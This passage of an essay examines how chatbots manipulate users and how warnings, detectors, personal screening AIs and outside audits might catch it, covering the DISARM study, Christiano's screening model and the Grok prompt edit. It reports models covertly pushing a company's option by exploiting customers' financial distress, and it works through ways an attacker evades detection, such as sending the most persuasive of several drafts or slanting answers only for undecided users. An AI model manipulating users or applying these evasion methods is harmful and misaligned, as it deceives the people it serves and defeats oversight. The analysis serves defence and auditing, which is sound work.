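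The 12-point gap in belief shift is a safer figure than the 78% reduction the researchers describe. Everyone discussed a statement they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate the statement again, whatever happens in between. This may account for some of the shift in both groups.

The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the tags made people resist, part of the benefit came from the chatbot backing off, which a more persistent manipulator would not do.

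A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody in the study talked to an honest chatbot. People may have learned from the tags to recognise manipulation, or they may have come to distrust everything the chatbot wrote. Either would reduce the shift. There is some sign of wider distrust. Among people who used DISARM, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while it hardly changed among the others. A fairer test would add an honest chatbot, with a few false tags, and measure whether people still took its good advice.

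People challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of messages and disputed its claims in 28%. In about 40% they carried on the conversation, although that figure seems to include messages sent before the first warning, roughly three in every eight. Those who carried on more often also shifted more, but the researchers point out that people who were harder to persuade may have been more willing to push back.

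### What DISARM cannot mark

DISARM highlights words, so it can't mark what a chatbot leaves out. Suppose someone asks how to manage her savings, and the chatbot is secretly trying to move her towards high-risk investments. DISARM can mark the sentence that flatters her boldness, but if the chatbot never mentions an ordinary savings account, there is no phrase to mark. DISARM comes closest to showing the omission in its summary, which describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

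An interface that reads a chatbot's plans could in principle list what the chatbot decided to withhold, but only if the chatbot wrote those decisions down. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval justified harmful advice in their reasoning as good for the user, so an interface that relied on that reasoning might find nothing to flag. DISARM would also have had little to tag in the farm trial, where the agent argued honestly.

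### Simpler warnings

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. Their posts and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the answer the assistant favoured.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then tested whether a warning would prevent this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position,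 on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Giving another group a list of the same arguments to read before writing had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them beforehand that the assistant was biased, and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. It is unclear how forceful the warning was, because Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

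Labels that identify AI as the author have also done little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label shifted by almost the same amount as people who saw no label, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label reduced the shift by more than about 1.7 points.

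*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports more mixed results. In one study it covers, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But an argument may still influence people who rate it as unpersuasive. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of political messages don't reliably match the messages' effect on opinions.

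The label may also have failed because the arguments were sound, and learning that an AI wrote them didn't show readers that anything was wrong with them. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, which relied on evidence and expert opinion. A label identifies text as AI-written but doesn't reveal what the writer wanted or left out, which is usually where the danger lies.

### Why knowing about an influence may not undo it

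To correct for an influence, a person has to believe that it affected her and know in which direction and by how much. Most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Someone who thinks this will assume that a warning applies to other people.

The influence may also work through the person's own writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, but she listed three candidates: people may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or later recall the assistant's arguments more easily. If either of the first two is correct, a warning about the assistant doesn't help much, because the writer still thinks of the essay as hers.

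*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds a related explanation, based on interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions. When they wrote with an opinionated assistant, they shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. A writer who has been warned can reject every suggestion but still spend her time on the assistant's topics, and so never think of an objection that would have occurred to her if she were writing alone.

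Some people notice an influence and accept it because the result is convenient. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers had pointed them out.

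Unlike the failed warnings, DISARM put tags next to the manipulative phrases, named the tactic, and described the aim, which told people which way to correct. Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. The DISARM result is consistent with that but can't confirm it, because the study tested the tags, explanations and summary together, and in a chat instead of a writing tool. A follow-up experiment could give writers tags that mark the biased suggestions, with and without a statement of which side the assistant favours.

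### When most alarms are false

A product without access to a chatbot's plans would need a detector that reads only the text. Suppose that 2% of the messages a person receives are manipulative. The detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the honest ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 messages:

- 20 are manipulative, and the detector flags 18 of them.
- 980 are honest, and it flags 98 of those.

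It raises 116 alarms, of which 18 (about 16%) are correct. Someone who reads 50 messages a day would see about six alarms, and on average one would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are manipulative, the share of alarms that are correct is:

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

When manipulation is rare, the honest messages are so numerous that even a small error rate among them outweighs the true alarms. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the shares are:

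| Share of messages that are manipulative | 90% specificity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | over 99% |
| 80% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

The bottom row is closer to the DISARM study, where every conversation was with a manipulative chatbot. A detector that performed well in that study could be almost useless on ordinary messages.

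Several alarms about the same chatbot are better evidence than one. If the detector's errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability of manipulation from 16% to 62%, and a third to 94%. But a detector that mistakes warmth for flattery will make the same mistake throughout a friendly conversation, so its errors are not independent.

The harm false alarms do depends on how people respond to them. If someone only asks for a second opinion, five unnecessary questions for each useful one may be acceptable when the decision is important. If she stops trusting an honest adviser, the harm is much greater. She may also start ignoring the alarms, as people often do with security warnings.

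This arithmetic depends on people agreeing about which messages are manipulative. The two DISARM researchers agreed only moderately, even though they had a list of tactics and had designed the chatbot themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of AI, treats the disputed definition of manipulation as one of the main obstacles to detection. Without an agreed definition, nobody can estimate a detector's sensitivity with much confidence.

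Monitors also need access to what a system writes, which intrudes on private conversations. Training a model to avoid manipulation can backfire, because rewarding answers that look truthful may teach it subtler deception. Rules strict enough to stop most manipulation would probably also restrict useful influence, such as a tutor's encouragement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little support for leaving detection to users. It cites evidence that people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are deceived just as readily as others, and it finds limited evidence that teaching people about AI protects them.

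### Checks that people can make themselves

People who write down their view before asking a chatbot can compare it with their view afterwards. The comparison can reveal that their opinion moved, whether through flattery, one-sided argument or omission, but not whether the change was justified. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. In the second autocomplete experiment, opinions that participants had given weeks earlier revealed a shift that most people did not notice.

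The record doesn't prevent the shift, however, and it helps only someone who goes back to it and asks what changed her mind. Everyone in the DISARM study rated their statement before the conversation, and those without warnings still moved by 15 points. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed.

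Asking for the best case for each side is useful against one-sided advice, such as the agent's arguments in the farm trial or a chatbot's support in a quarrel, but the evidence for it is thin. In the DISARM study, 5.5% of messages asked for another perspective. People who redirected the chatbot in this or similar ways shifted slightly less, but the link disappeared in a second statistical test, and the researchers had not assigned anyone to try it. A manipulative chatbot can also write a weak case for the side it opposes. Getting the opposing case from another system is safer, as is starting a new conversation and claiming to hold the opposite view. If the chatbot agrees with both versions, it is probably flattering the user.

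An outside channel can expose false claims, and also omissions if the person asks an open question. Asking a financial adviser "is this fund any good?" will get an answer about the fund, while "what should I do with this money?" might bring up the savings account that the chatbot never mentioned. Asking the chatbot for sources is a weaker check because the chatbot chooses them, and even these requests made up only 1.1% of messages in the DISARM study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that competing viewpoints could limit the influence of any one source. This is a reason to expect outside channels to help, though the experiments on warnings didn't measure how much.

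An answer with a missing option looks complete, so a person needs a list from another source to find what a chatbot left out. Before asking, she can write down the options she already knows and see which ones never come up. If the chatbot has summarised a document, she can compare a few passages with the original. These checks could reveal a withheld option or a slanted summary, but not an option that is also missing from her list. None of the warning studies tested them, although they address the kind of manipulation that DISARM is least able to show.

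Asking who gains from a change of mind can reveal a commercial or political motive, but it helps less with flattery or a preference that a model picked up by accident in training. The closest thing to a test of this check came at the end of the DISARM study, when the researchers told all participants what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people who had received no warnings, the average rating of their intention to follow the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 among people who had used DISARM, measured before the researchers told them anything. A plain note about a sales commission would probably have had less effect than learning that the chatbot had deliberately manipulated them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also cites research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.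 A person who spots a motive therefore still needs to check the advice elsewhere, preferably before deciding to take it.

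## Personal AI that screens incoming messages

Few people will check every message and piece of advice themselves, but software could do it for them. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a person's own AI could read each message first and tell her what effect the sender wants it to have. He suggested this in the LessWrong comments on his short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

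In the story, AI systems come to run factories, investment funds and armies that people no longer understand. People judge these systems by their results, and keep adding cameras and audits to ensure that any problem is reported. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked why the people in the story had not gone "collectively insane" from AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that their own AI was good enough to keep most of the propaganda away from them. Dai asked how, and they debated what such a defence would have to do.

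### What the screening would involve

In Christiano's picture, if a message would lead the user to a false conclusion, the AI explains the likely error. If the message contains a threat, the AI helps her follow whatever policy she has chosen for dealing with threats. It can also hold a message back or report it to a reputation system.

Many senders would also have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability before the recipient read anything from them. This would make even weak detection useful. Suppose a sender loses $50 if a message is found to be manipulative, and the screening catches one manipulative message in ten. Each attack then costs $5 on average, which would make a mass campaign unprofitable but not deter someone who is after a pensioner's savings. If the screening also wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred, honest senders pay an average of 50 cents per message.

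Christiano expected some people to be more careful than others, as they are with computer security. He thought the people who were easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future, at least for a while. He also thought the whole problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not particularly hard in principle.

### Why the defender might keep up

He is optimistic about the principle because he thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. An attacker who writes many drafts and sends the one most likely to mislead must be able to predict how each will affect the reader. A defender with the same ability can predict the effect of the message that arrives and warn the reader.

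Christiano supports this with a simple model. Let X be the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection, X′ the judgment she actually reaches, and X″ her AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′. The AI acts on X″. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well.

If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in a direction he can predict. If he could foresee that M would raise the estimate, the AI could foresee it too and would already have corrected for it. With I for the attacker's information and E for an average, or expected, value:

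E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I]

M does not appear on the right because sending a message doesn't change what she would conclude after ideal reflection.

Suppose X is a woman's considered rating of a political movement from 0 to 100. Her AI's starting estimate of X is 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The ratings she gives aloud usually differ from X by a random error with the same standard deviation, so the AI weights a stated rating and its starting estimate equally, and a stated 70 would raise its estimate to 60. An attacker then sends her a message that raises people's stated ratings by 20 points on average. The AI subtracts 20 from her stated rating to correct for this, so a stated 70 now leaves its estimate at 50.

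An attacker who can't steer the AI can still make it worse at serving her. If the message's effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10, her stated rating gives the AI less information than before, and the AI should give it only a third of the weight. Christiano's model includes this loss of information.

The model also protects the AI's estimate but not the woman's opinion. After reading the message, she rates the movement at 70, while her AI still acts as though she had said 50. To protect her opinion, the AI would have had to warn her about the message or withhold it.

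### Eight drafts

The hardest attack to screen out looks like ordinary conversation. Dai imagined someone telling an AI assistant to talk with Christiano, perhaps for years, to convert him to some religion, ideology or moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends. Christiano simplified this to an attacker who generates several things that a person might naturally say and sends whichever is most persuasive, so an honest person could have written any of the messages.

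If the attacker writes eight drafts of each message and sends the most persuasive, and the persuasiveness of drafts and honest messages follows the same normal distribution, the messages sent will average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. One such message is weak evidence of manipulation, because about 8% of honest messages are at least that persuasive. But the average of four honest messages has a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5, standard deviations, so four messages that average 1.42 are about 2.8 standard errors above the mean. Only about one honest sender in 400 would reach that level by chance.

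An attacker can adjust his method. The table shows how many messages he can send, on average, before the evidence against him reaches 2.8 standard errors, and how far he has pushed the reader by then if the messages' effects add together.

| Attacker sends the best of | Average push per message | Messages until detection | Total push by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 drafts | 0.56 | 25 | 14.1 |
| 4 drafts | 1.03 | 8 | 8.2 |
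| 8 drafts | 1.42 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 100 drafts | 2.51 | 2 | 5.0 |

Choosing from more drafts makes each message more persuasive, but it also gets the attacker detected sooner. A patient attacker who chooses between two drafts gets more than twice as far before being detected as one who chooses among eight. Dai's worry about conversations that last for years therefore seems justified.

These figures assume that the defender knows the distribution of normal messages, and it may not. Suppose an honest friend writes well, and her messages are on average half a standard deviation more persuasive than the defender expects. After 32 messages, the evidence against her is as strong as it was against the eight-draft attacker after four messages. Christiano acknowledges the difficulty. The defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion, but it never sees the drafts the attacker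 threw away, so it can't easily distinguish a suspicious run of persuasive messages from a good case for a true conclusion.

### Honest changes of mind and philosophical mistakes

Dai first guessed that a screening AI would work by modelling the sender. Christiano's AI would predict what Dai might say if he had not been manipulated, and treat anything unusual as a sign that another AI had manipulated him. But people sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways. If Dai did so and wanted to talk about it, his own AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and more likely to block him. He might then decide not to send it.

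If enough people made that decision, the filters' predictions would determine which moral and philosophical ideas spread. The mistake could also be hard to reverse, because people would need to work together to improve the filters but couldn't tell whether someone proposing a change was helping or attacking.

Christiano answered that he had a different method in mind, in which the AI would judge a message by its effect on the reader, not by whether the sender is malicious or compromised. This would help an honest person with a surprising view, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who sends it. But he agreed that against the attack with several drafts, his method would look a lot like the one Dai had described, because the defender has to compare the messages with what people would normally say.

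Judging effects also requires knowing which effects are bad. Dai pointed out that an attacker could argue for a false philosophical conclusion in a way that hides the error from both the reader and her AI. They could find it reliably only if they knew which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out. A claim about a refund is much easier to check than one about what people owe to future generations.

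Christiano replied that people could postpone such questions. During a period of rapid technological change, they could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and return to moral argument when it was safer. He still worried about whether people would really stop arguing and whether communities could learn to trust one another again afterwards. The first concerned him more, since people might go on debating online and instruct their AI not to protect them. This seems likely, because few people would agree to put off discussing right and wrong, and elections and wars would force them to discuss it anyway.

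Christiano also listed gaps in his own model. Nobody has defined the ideal reflection that produces X, and a useful AI would defer to its user in more complicated ways than treating her opinions as evidence. Other people's views are evidence about X too, and the attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't, such as that three of the user's friends share an opinion because he persuaded all three. Christiano thought the attack with several drafts could succeed only when the right conclusion depended on things that others know and the user and her AI don't, but this is true of most conversations from which people learn anything.

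### How well AI detects manipulation

Recent experiments bear on the claim that recognising manipulation is about as hard as producing it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models act as a company's chat assistant and recorded which of two options each recommended. They then told each model to promote the other option. In one case, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had not been told to promote either option. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

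Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and twelve used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. The researchers then tested whether other AI systems could recognise such replies without seeing the company's instructions. General-purpose models with no special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of these judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, had also written some of the replies, so being able to write manipulative messages didn't make models good at spotting them.

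Detectors the researchers trained on labelled examples reached 79% accuracy, even though they were much smaller than the chatbots. This is better news for Christiano, because it suggests that a defender with suitable examples may need less general ability than the attacker. But these detectors did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training, and 79% accuracy is too low for an ordinary inbox. If 2% of messages were manipulative, and a detector caught 79% of those and let through 79% of honest ones, only about 7% of the messages it flagged would be manipulative.

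The judges may have lacked information more than ability. Jiang and colleagues had first used two other language models to label the replies, and had told them which option the company wanted to promote. When the two models agreed, their labels matched the human annotators' 96% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the labelling models were different from the judges and had more detailed instructions. But it fits Christiano's condition that the defender must know what the attacker knows, and a personal AI will rarely know what a company has told its assistant.

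A personal AI can sometimes do without that knowledge. Models without a hidden goal clearly preferred one option in 96% of the combinations of model and scenario. The personal AI could answer the customer's question itself, notice that it would choose the refund, and tell her that it disagrees with the airline's assistant, without having to decide whether the assistant's reply was manipulative. This works for refunds and insurance, where the AI can form its own view, but not for news about a friend.

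Christiano's defence depends most on predicting how a message will change its reader. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction with 1,035 people, who rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot about an everyday question. Some of the chatbots had hidden aims, either harmful or benign. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better. Their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, although some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

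A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in belief change. This limits the attacker too, because the draft he thinks is the most persuasive often won't be. But it also weakens the argument from equal ability, because two systems can be equally good at predicting people and still disagree about which message is dangerous. Suppose attacker and defender use different models, each with a correlation of 0.4 with the true effect, and the models' errors are unrelated. Their predictions then have a correlation of only 0.16 with each other. The defender's model scores the eight-draft attacker's messages an average of just 0.23 standard deviations above normal, so the defender needs about 150 of them, instead of four, to reach the same level of suspicion. Real models learn from similar data and share many errors, so the true number is probably between four and 150.

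The disputed definition of manipulation is a problem here too. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 simulated conversations, relies on an AI judge and concedes that judging covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. A detector that agrees with such a judge may therefore have learned only to match its interpretations.

### When one side has the better AI

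Attackers and defenders may also differ in ability, and a person with a weak AI may not know that it is weak. In the bargaining experiment mentioned earlier, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. In some versions of the market, a coin flip decided whether a person's agent ran on the stronger model, Opus, or the weaker one, Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair whichever model represented them.

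Instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices these participants had set. By analogy, telling a weak screening AI to be more suspicious might only make it block legitimate messages more often.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at a single company, so the gap could differ among strangers. Other research also finds that the stronger agent tends to win. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that consumers with less capable agents face significant losses against stronger ones. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that more capable models capture more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that no rational party would sign.

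These studies tested bargaining rather than screening, and none of the agents had to detect a manipulative message. But the results suggest it is a poor assumption that the people most at risk can match their attackers. A company that writes to a million customers can spread the cost of the best available model across all of them, while each customer pays for her own protection. Christiano's argument covered only defenders who can match their attackers. For everyone else, he relied on deposits, legal liability and the hope that society would make good security habits as easy as possible.

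### The screening AI is also a curator

An AI that withholds some of a person's messages is also an AI curator. One example is the assistant that left a brother's message out of a woman's morning summary. Its developer could say that the assistant predicted the message would upset her and protected her from it.

A personal AI that explains messages instead of blocking them leaves its user more freedom, but its explanations also influence her. If she reads "your brother wants you to feel guilty" before she reads his letter, she will probably see the letter as an attempt to make her feel guilty. Even if the description is accurate, it may keep her from noticing what else he wanted, such as to tell her that their mother is ill. The argument that an equally capable AI can detect manipulation doesn't apply to her own AI unless she has another AI to check it.

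A second AI helps only if its reports depend on the truth. In Christiano's story, when people investigate an alleged problem, some of their AI auditors report that nothing is wrong. Others, which people have trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way that people understand. Neither kind of report is evidence, because the auditors would make it whether or not there was a problem.

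The user's ratings are also a poor check, because she can't complain about an honest message she never saw. If the developer trains the AI on her complaints, it will learn to block too much.

She can correct for this by reading some of what it withheld. If she picks 59 withheld messages at random and finds that the AI was right to withhold all of them, she can be 95% confident that it was wrong about no more than 5% of the messages it withheld. She should read them without the AI's descriptions, and perhaps ask a friend to read them too, in case a manipulative message persuades her that it is harmless. The list of messages has to come from her mail provider, because the screening AI could selectively omit messages from its own list.

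## Grok and its owner: power over a curator, and what outsiders can check

Whoever runs an AI curator can, with a single edit, change what it tells all its users. In May 2025 someone did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions under posts on X, the social network Musk also controls. Users noticed the edit the same day because the results were absurd. They would probably have missed a more careful edit, and outsiders have few ways to look for one.

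### The edit of 14 May 2025

Gizmodo reported that on Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The following night, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, someone had changed the system prompt for the version of Grok that replies on X. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its policies. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee and adds that it skipped xAI's normal code review.

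xAI did not name the person or publish the altered wording. Grok itself wrote that its instructions told it to accept the story of a white genocide as real and to bring it up even when a question was unrelated. Chatbots can invent such accounts, so this is weak evidence, but it matches what users saw.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for a February incident. Grok later posted comments questioning the accepted Holocaust death toll, and xAI did not initially say whether the May edit had caused them.

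Grok's replies on X can't show who wanted the message, because users would have seen the same answers whether or not xAI's account is right. If it is right, one employee could change Grok's answers across the platform before any colleague had checked the change. Otherwise, somebody with more authority chose the message and the company concealed this.

### Why clumsy edits get caught

People noticed the edit because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it, in public replies that anyone could read and compare.

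Suppose the prompt had instead told Grok to mention attacks on white farmers first whenever someone asked about South Africa. Every answer would have been on topic, and every fact in it might have been true. Someone who asked a single question would have received a plausible answer and had no answer from the day before to compare it with.

The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often or how skilfully owners interfere. Suppose, using invented figures, that clumsy and careful edits are equally common, and that the public discovers 90% of the clumsy ones and 2% of the careful ones. Then about 98% of the discovered edits will be clumsy.

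After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. IT-Online quotes the company's promise that the public could review every change and comment on it. xAI also said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and would monitor Grok's answers constantly.

Publishing the prompt makes it riskier for an owner to slant a chatbot by editing that prompt, but he can still change its training examples, what its training rewards, or the search results it uses. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that the published prompt is the one in use.

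They could partly test this by giving the published prompt to the same model through a developer account and comparing the answers with Grok's replies on X. A consistent difference would show that something besides the published prompt was affecting the replies, though the cause might be harmless, such as fresher search results.

### What control of a persuasive curator is worth

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is an early argument that control of such systems could concentrate power. Kokotajlo's examples of persuasion tools include news feeds, chatbots, software that analyses audiences, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise one side on how to persuade the other. He expected these tools to become powerful well before AI could match people at everything. Propagandists used to get slow, unreliable feedback, but software can learn constantly from millions of conversations.

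In Kokotajlo's account, political and religious movements then use the tools on outsiders and on their own members, some of whom will gladly use them on themselves to become firmer believers. The balance between movements might stay the same if all had equally good tools, but larger movements have more money and data to build them, and the tools improve with use. He therefore expected movements to become fewer, stronger and more unified, and those that control the technology platforms to have an advantage.

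Small advantages can be enough. One of his examples is a tool that helps a movement's messages spread 10% better. If that advantage applied at each of ten rounds of sharing, a message would end up with about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as many readers as a rival message that started with the same number.

Kokotajlo hedged all this heavily. He thought progress would probably be gradual and defences would improve too, so people's collective ability to work out what is true would get somewhat worse but not collapse. One reader suggested that the number of movements might not fall, but that each might become harder to leave, and Kokotajlo accepted the point. Even then, debate between the movements would suffer, and people would have fewer sources that all sides trusted.

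*Risks from AI persuasion*, a later essay, adds AI companions and assistants as channels for influence, since people may spend a lot of time with them. Its worst case is a stable authoritarian regime, or isolated groups that can hardly cooperate. It also warns that careful efforts to make AI truthful could lock in present biases and assumptions. Anyone who wants regulators to keep chatbots neutral faces the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

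Newspaper owners have always been able to slant the news, but they need editors and reporters to do it, and those people can refuse, resign or tell a rival paper. By xAI's own account, the edit to Grok took only one person. A chatbot's owner can also reach the people who advise governments and companies. In the farm trial, analysts followed a hidden preference without suspecting it.

How much power this gives an owner depends on whether people have other sources of information. A slanted answer from Grok about an election may make little difference to someone who then reads two newspapers. If Grok also ranks the posts she sees, or drafts the briefing her boss reads, she has fewer sources independent of it.

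### From the laboratory to real life

The argument also depends on AI being good at changing minds. Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran what is probably the largest public study of this so far. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political issues with 19 language models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that opinions moved about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model.

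Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with information, mattered more. Tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. This counts against the part of Kokotajlo's argument that depends on personal data, at least for short conversations. It also means an owner could do without detailed profiles and have the model supply plenty of facts for one side. Users would find that hard to recognise as manipulation, and it might not be manipulation if the facts were true and fairly chosen.

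Simon also describes experiments during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. Conversations with a chatbot that supported a leading candidate changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements did, and again the persuasion seemed to come from relevant facts and evidence. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinion. They found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

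Simon doubts that these results will carry over fully to ordinary life. Researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot, but a campaign first has to get people's attention, which he considers harder than persuading them. Changing a view that someone already holds is harder still. The costs give some support to his caution. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A budget of $1 million would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which is a useful gain but not enough to make ordinary campaigning obsolete.

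His argument works better for campaigns than for the owner of a curator, who doesn't have to pay to reach users because they open the app and ask the questions themselves. The influence also persists outside the laboratory. The X feed experiment found modest shifts in political opinion among people using their own accounts.

An owner's influence is also limited because users hear from friends, rival chatbots and the other side's campaign, and because the effect of a single conversation may fade. The owner can have the chatbot repeat the message for months, but this gives outsiders more answers to examine.

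### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers about a politician are favourable, and that after an update the share rises to 55%. To find out, auditors would collect answers from both versions and compare the shares. The number they need from each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 50% to 55%:

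n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

| Favourable answers before and after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

A user who asked ten questions a week about the politician would need three years to collect 1,560 answers from the new version, and would need the same number from the old one. If 780 users each saved two answers from each version, together they would have enough, which is why audits need pooled data. Users could detect the May edit without statistics, because a single reply about South Africa under an unrelated post was enough to reveal it.

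Asking the same question 1,560 times would show only that the answer to that question had changed. Auditors need to put the same broad list of questions to both versions. They also have to classify each answer as favourable or not. If their classifier mislabels 10% of favourable answers and 10% of unfavourable ones, the five-point rise will look like four points, and they will need about 2,440 answers per version to detect it.

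Outsiders seldom know in advance which subject an owner might slant. If they test 20 subjects at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each subject lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of answers needed to about 2,970 per subject and version, or nearly 120,000 altogether.

An owner could also slant answers only for users who seem undecided. Suppose these users make up a tenth of the total, and the slant raises their share of favourable answers from 50% to 55%. The overall share then rises only to 50.5%, and auditors would need about 157,000 answers per version to detect the change. If they knew which users were undecided, they would again need only 1,560 answers per version from those users. But they would have to collect private information about people's politics, or create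 test accounts and guess which traits the system responds to.

Audits also take time. A group that collected 200 answers a day would need about eight days to detect a five-point shift, and it could do so only if it had been saving answers before the update. If an owner slanted answers in the last three days of an election campaign, the campaign would end before the group could detect the shift.

A successful audit would show that answers had changed, but not why they had changed or which version was fairer. For example, the politician might have done something popular in the meantime. Asking other chatbots the same questions over the same period would help rule this out, provided their owners had not changed them too.

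### What the AI Act would require someone to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if a case meets all five of its elements.

| Element | Difficulty in a case about slanted answers |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Little, since the chatbot is a public product |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | One-sided but true answers may not qualify, and the evidence of purpose is inside the company |
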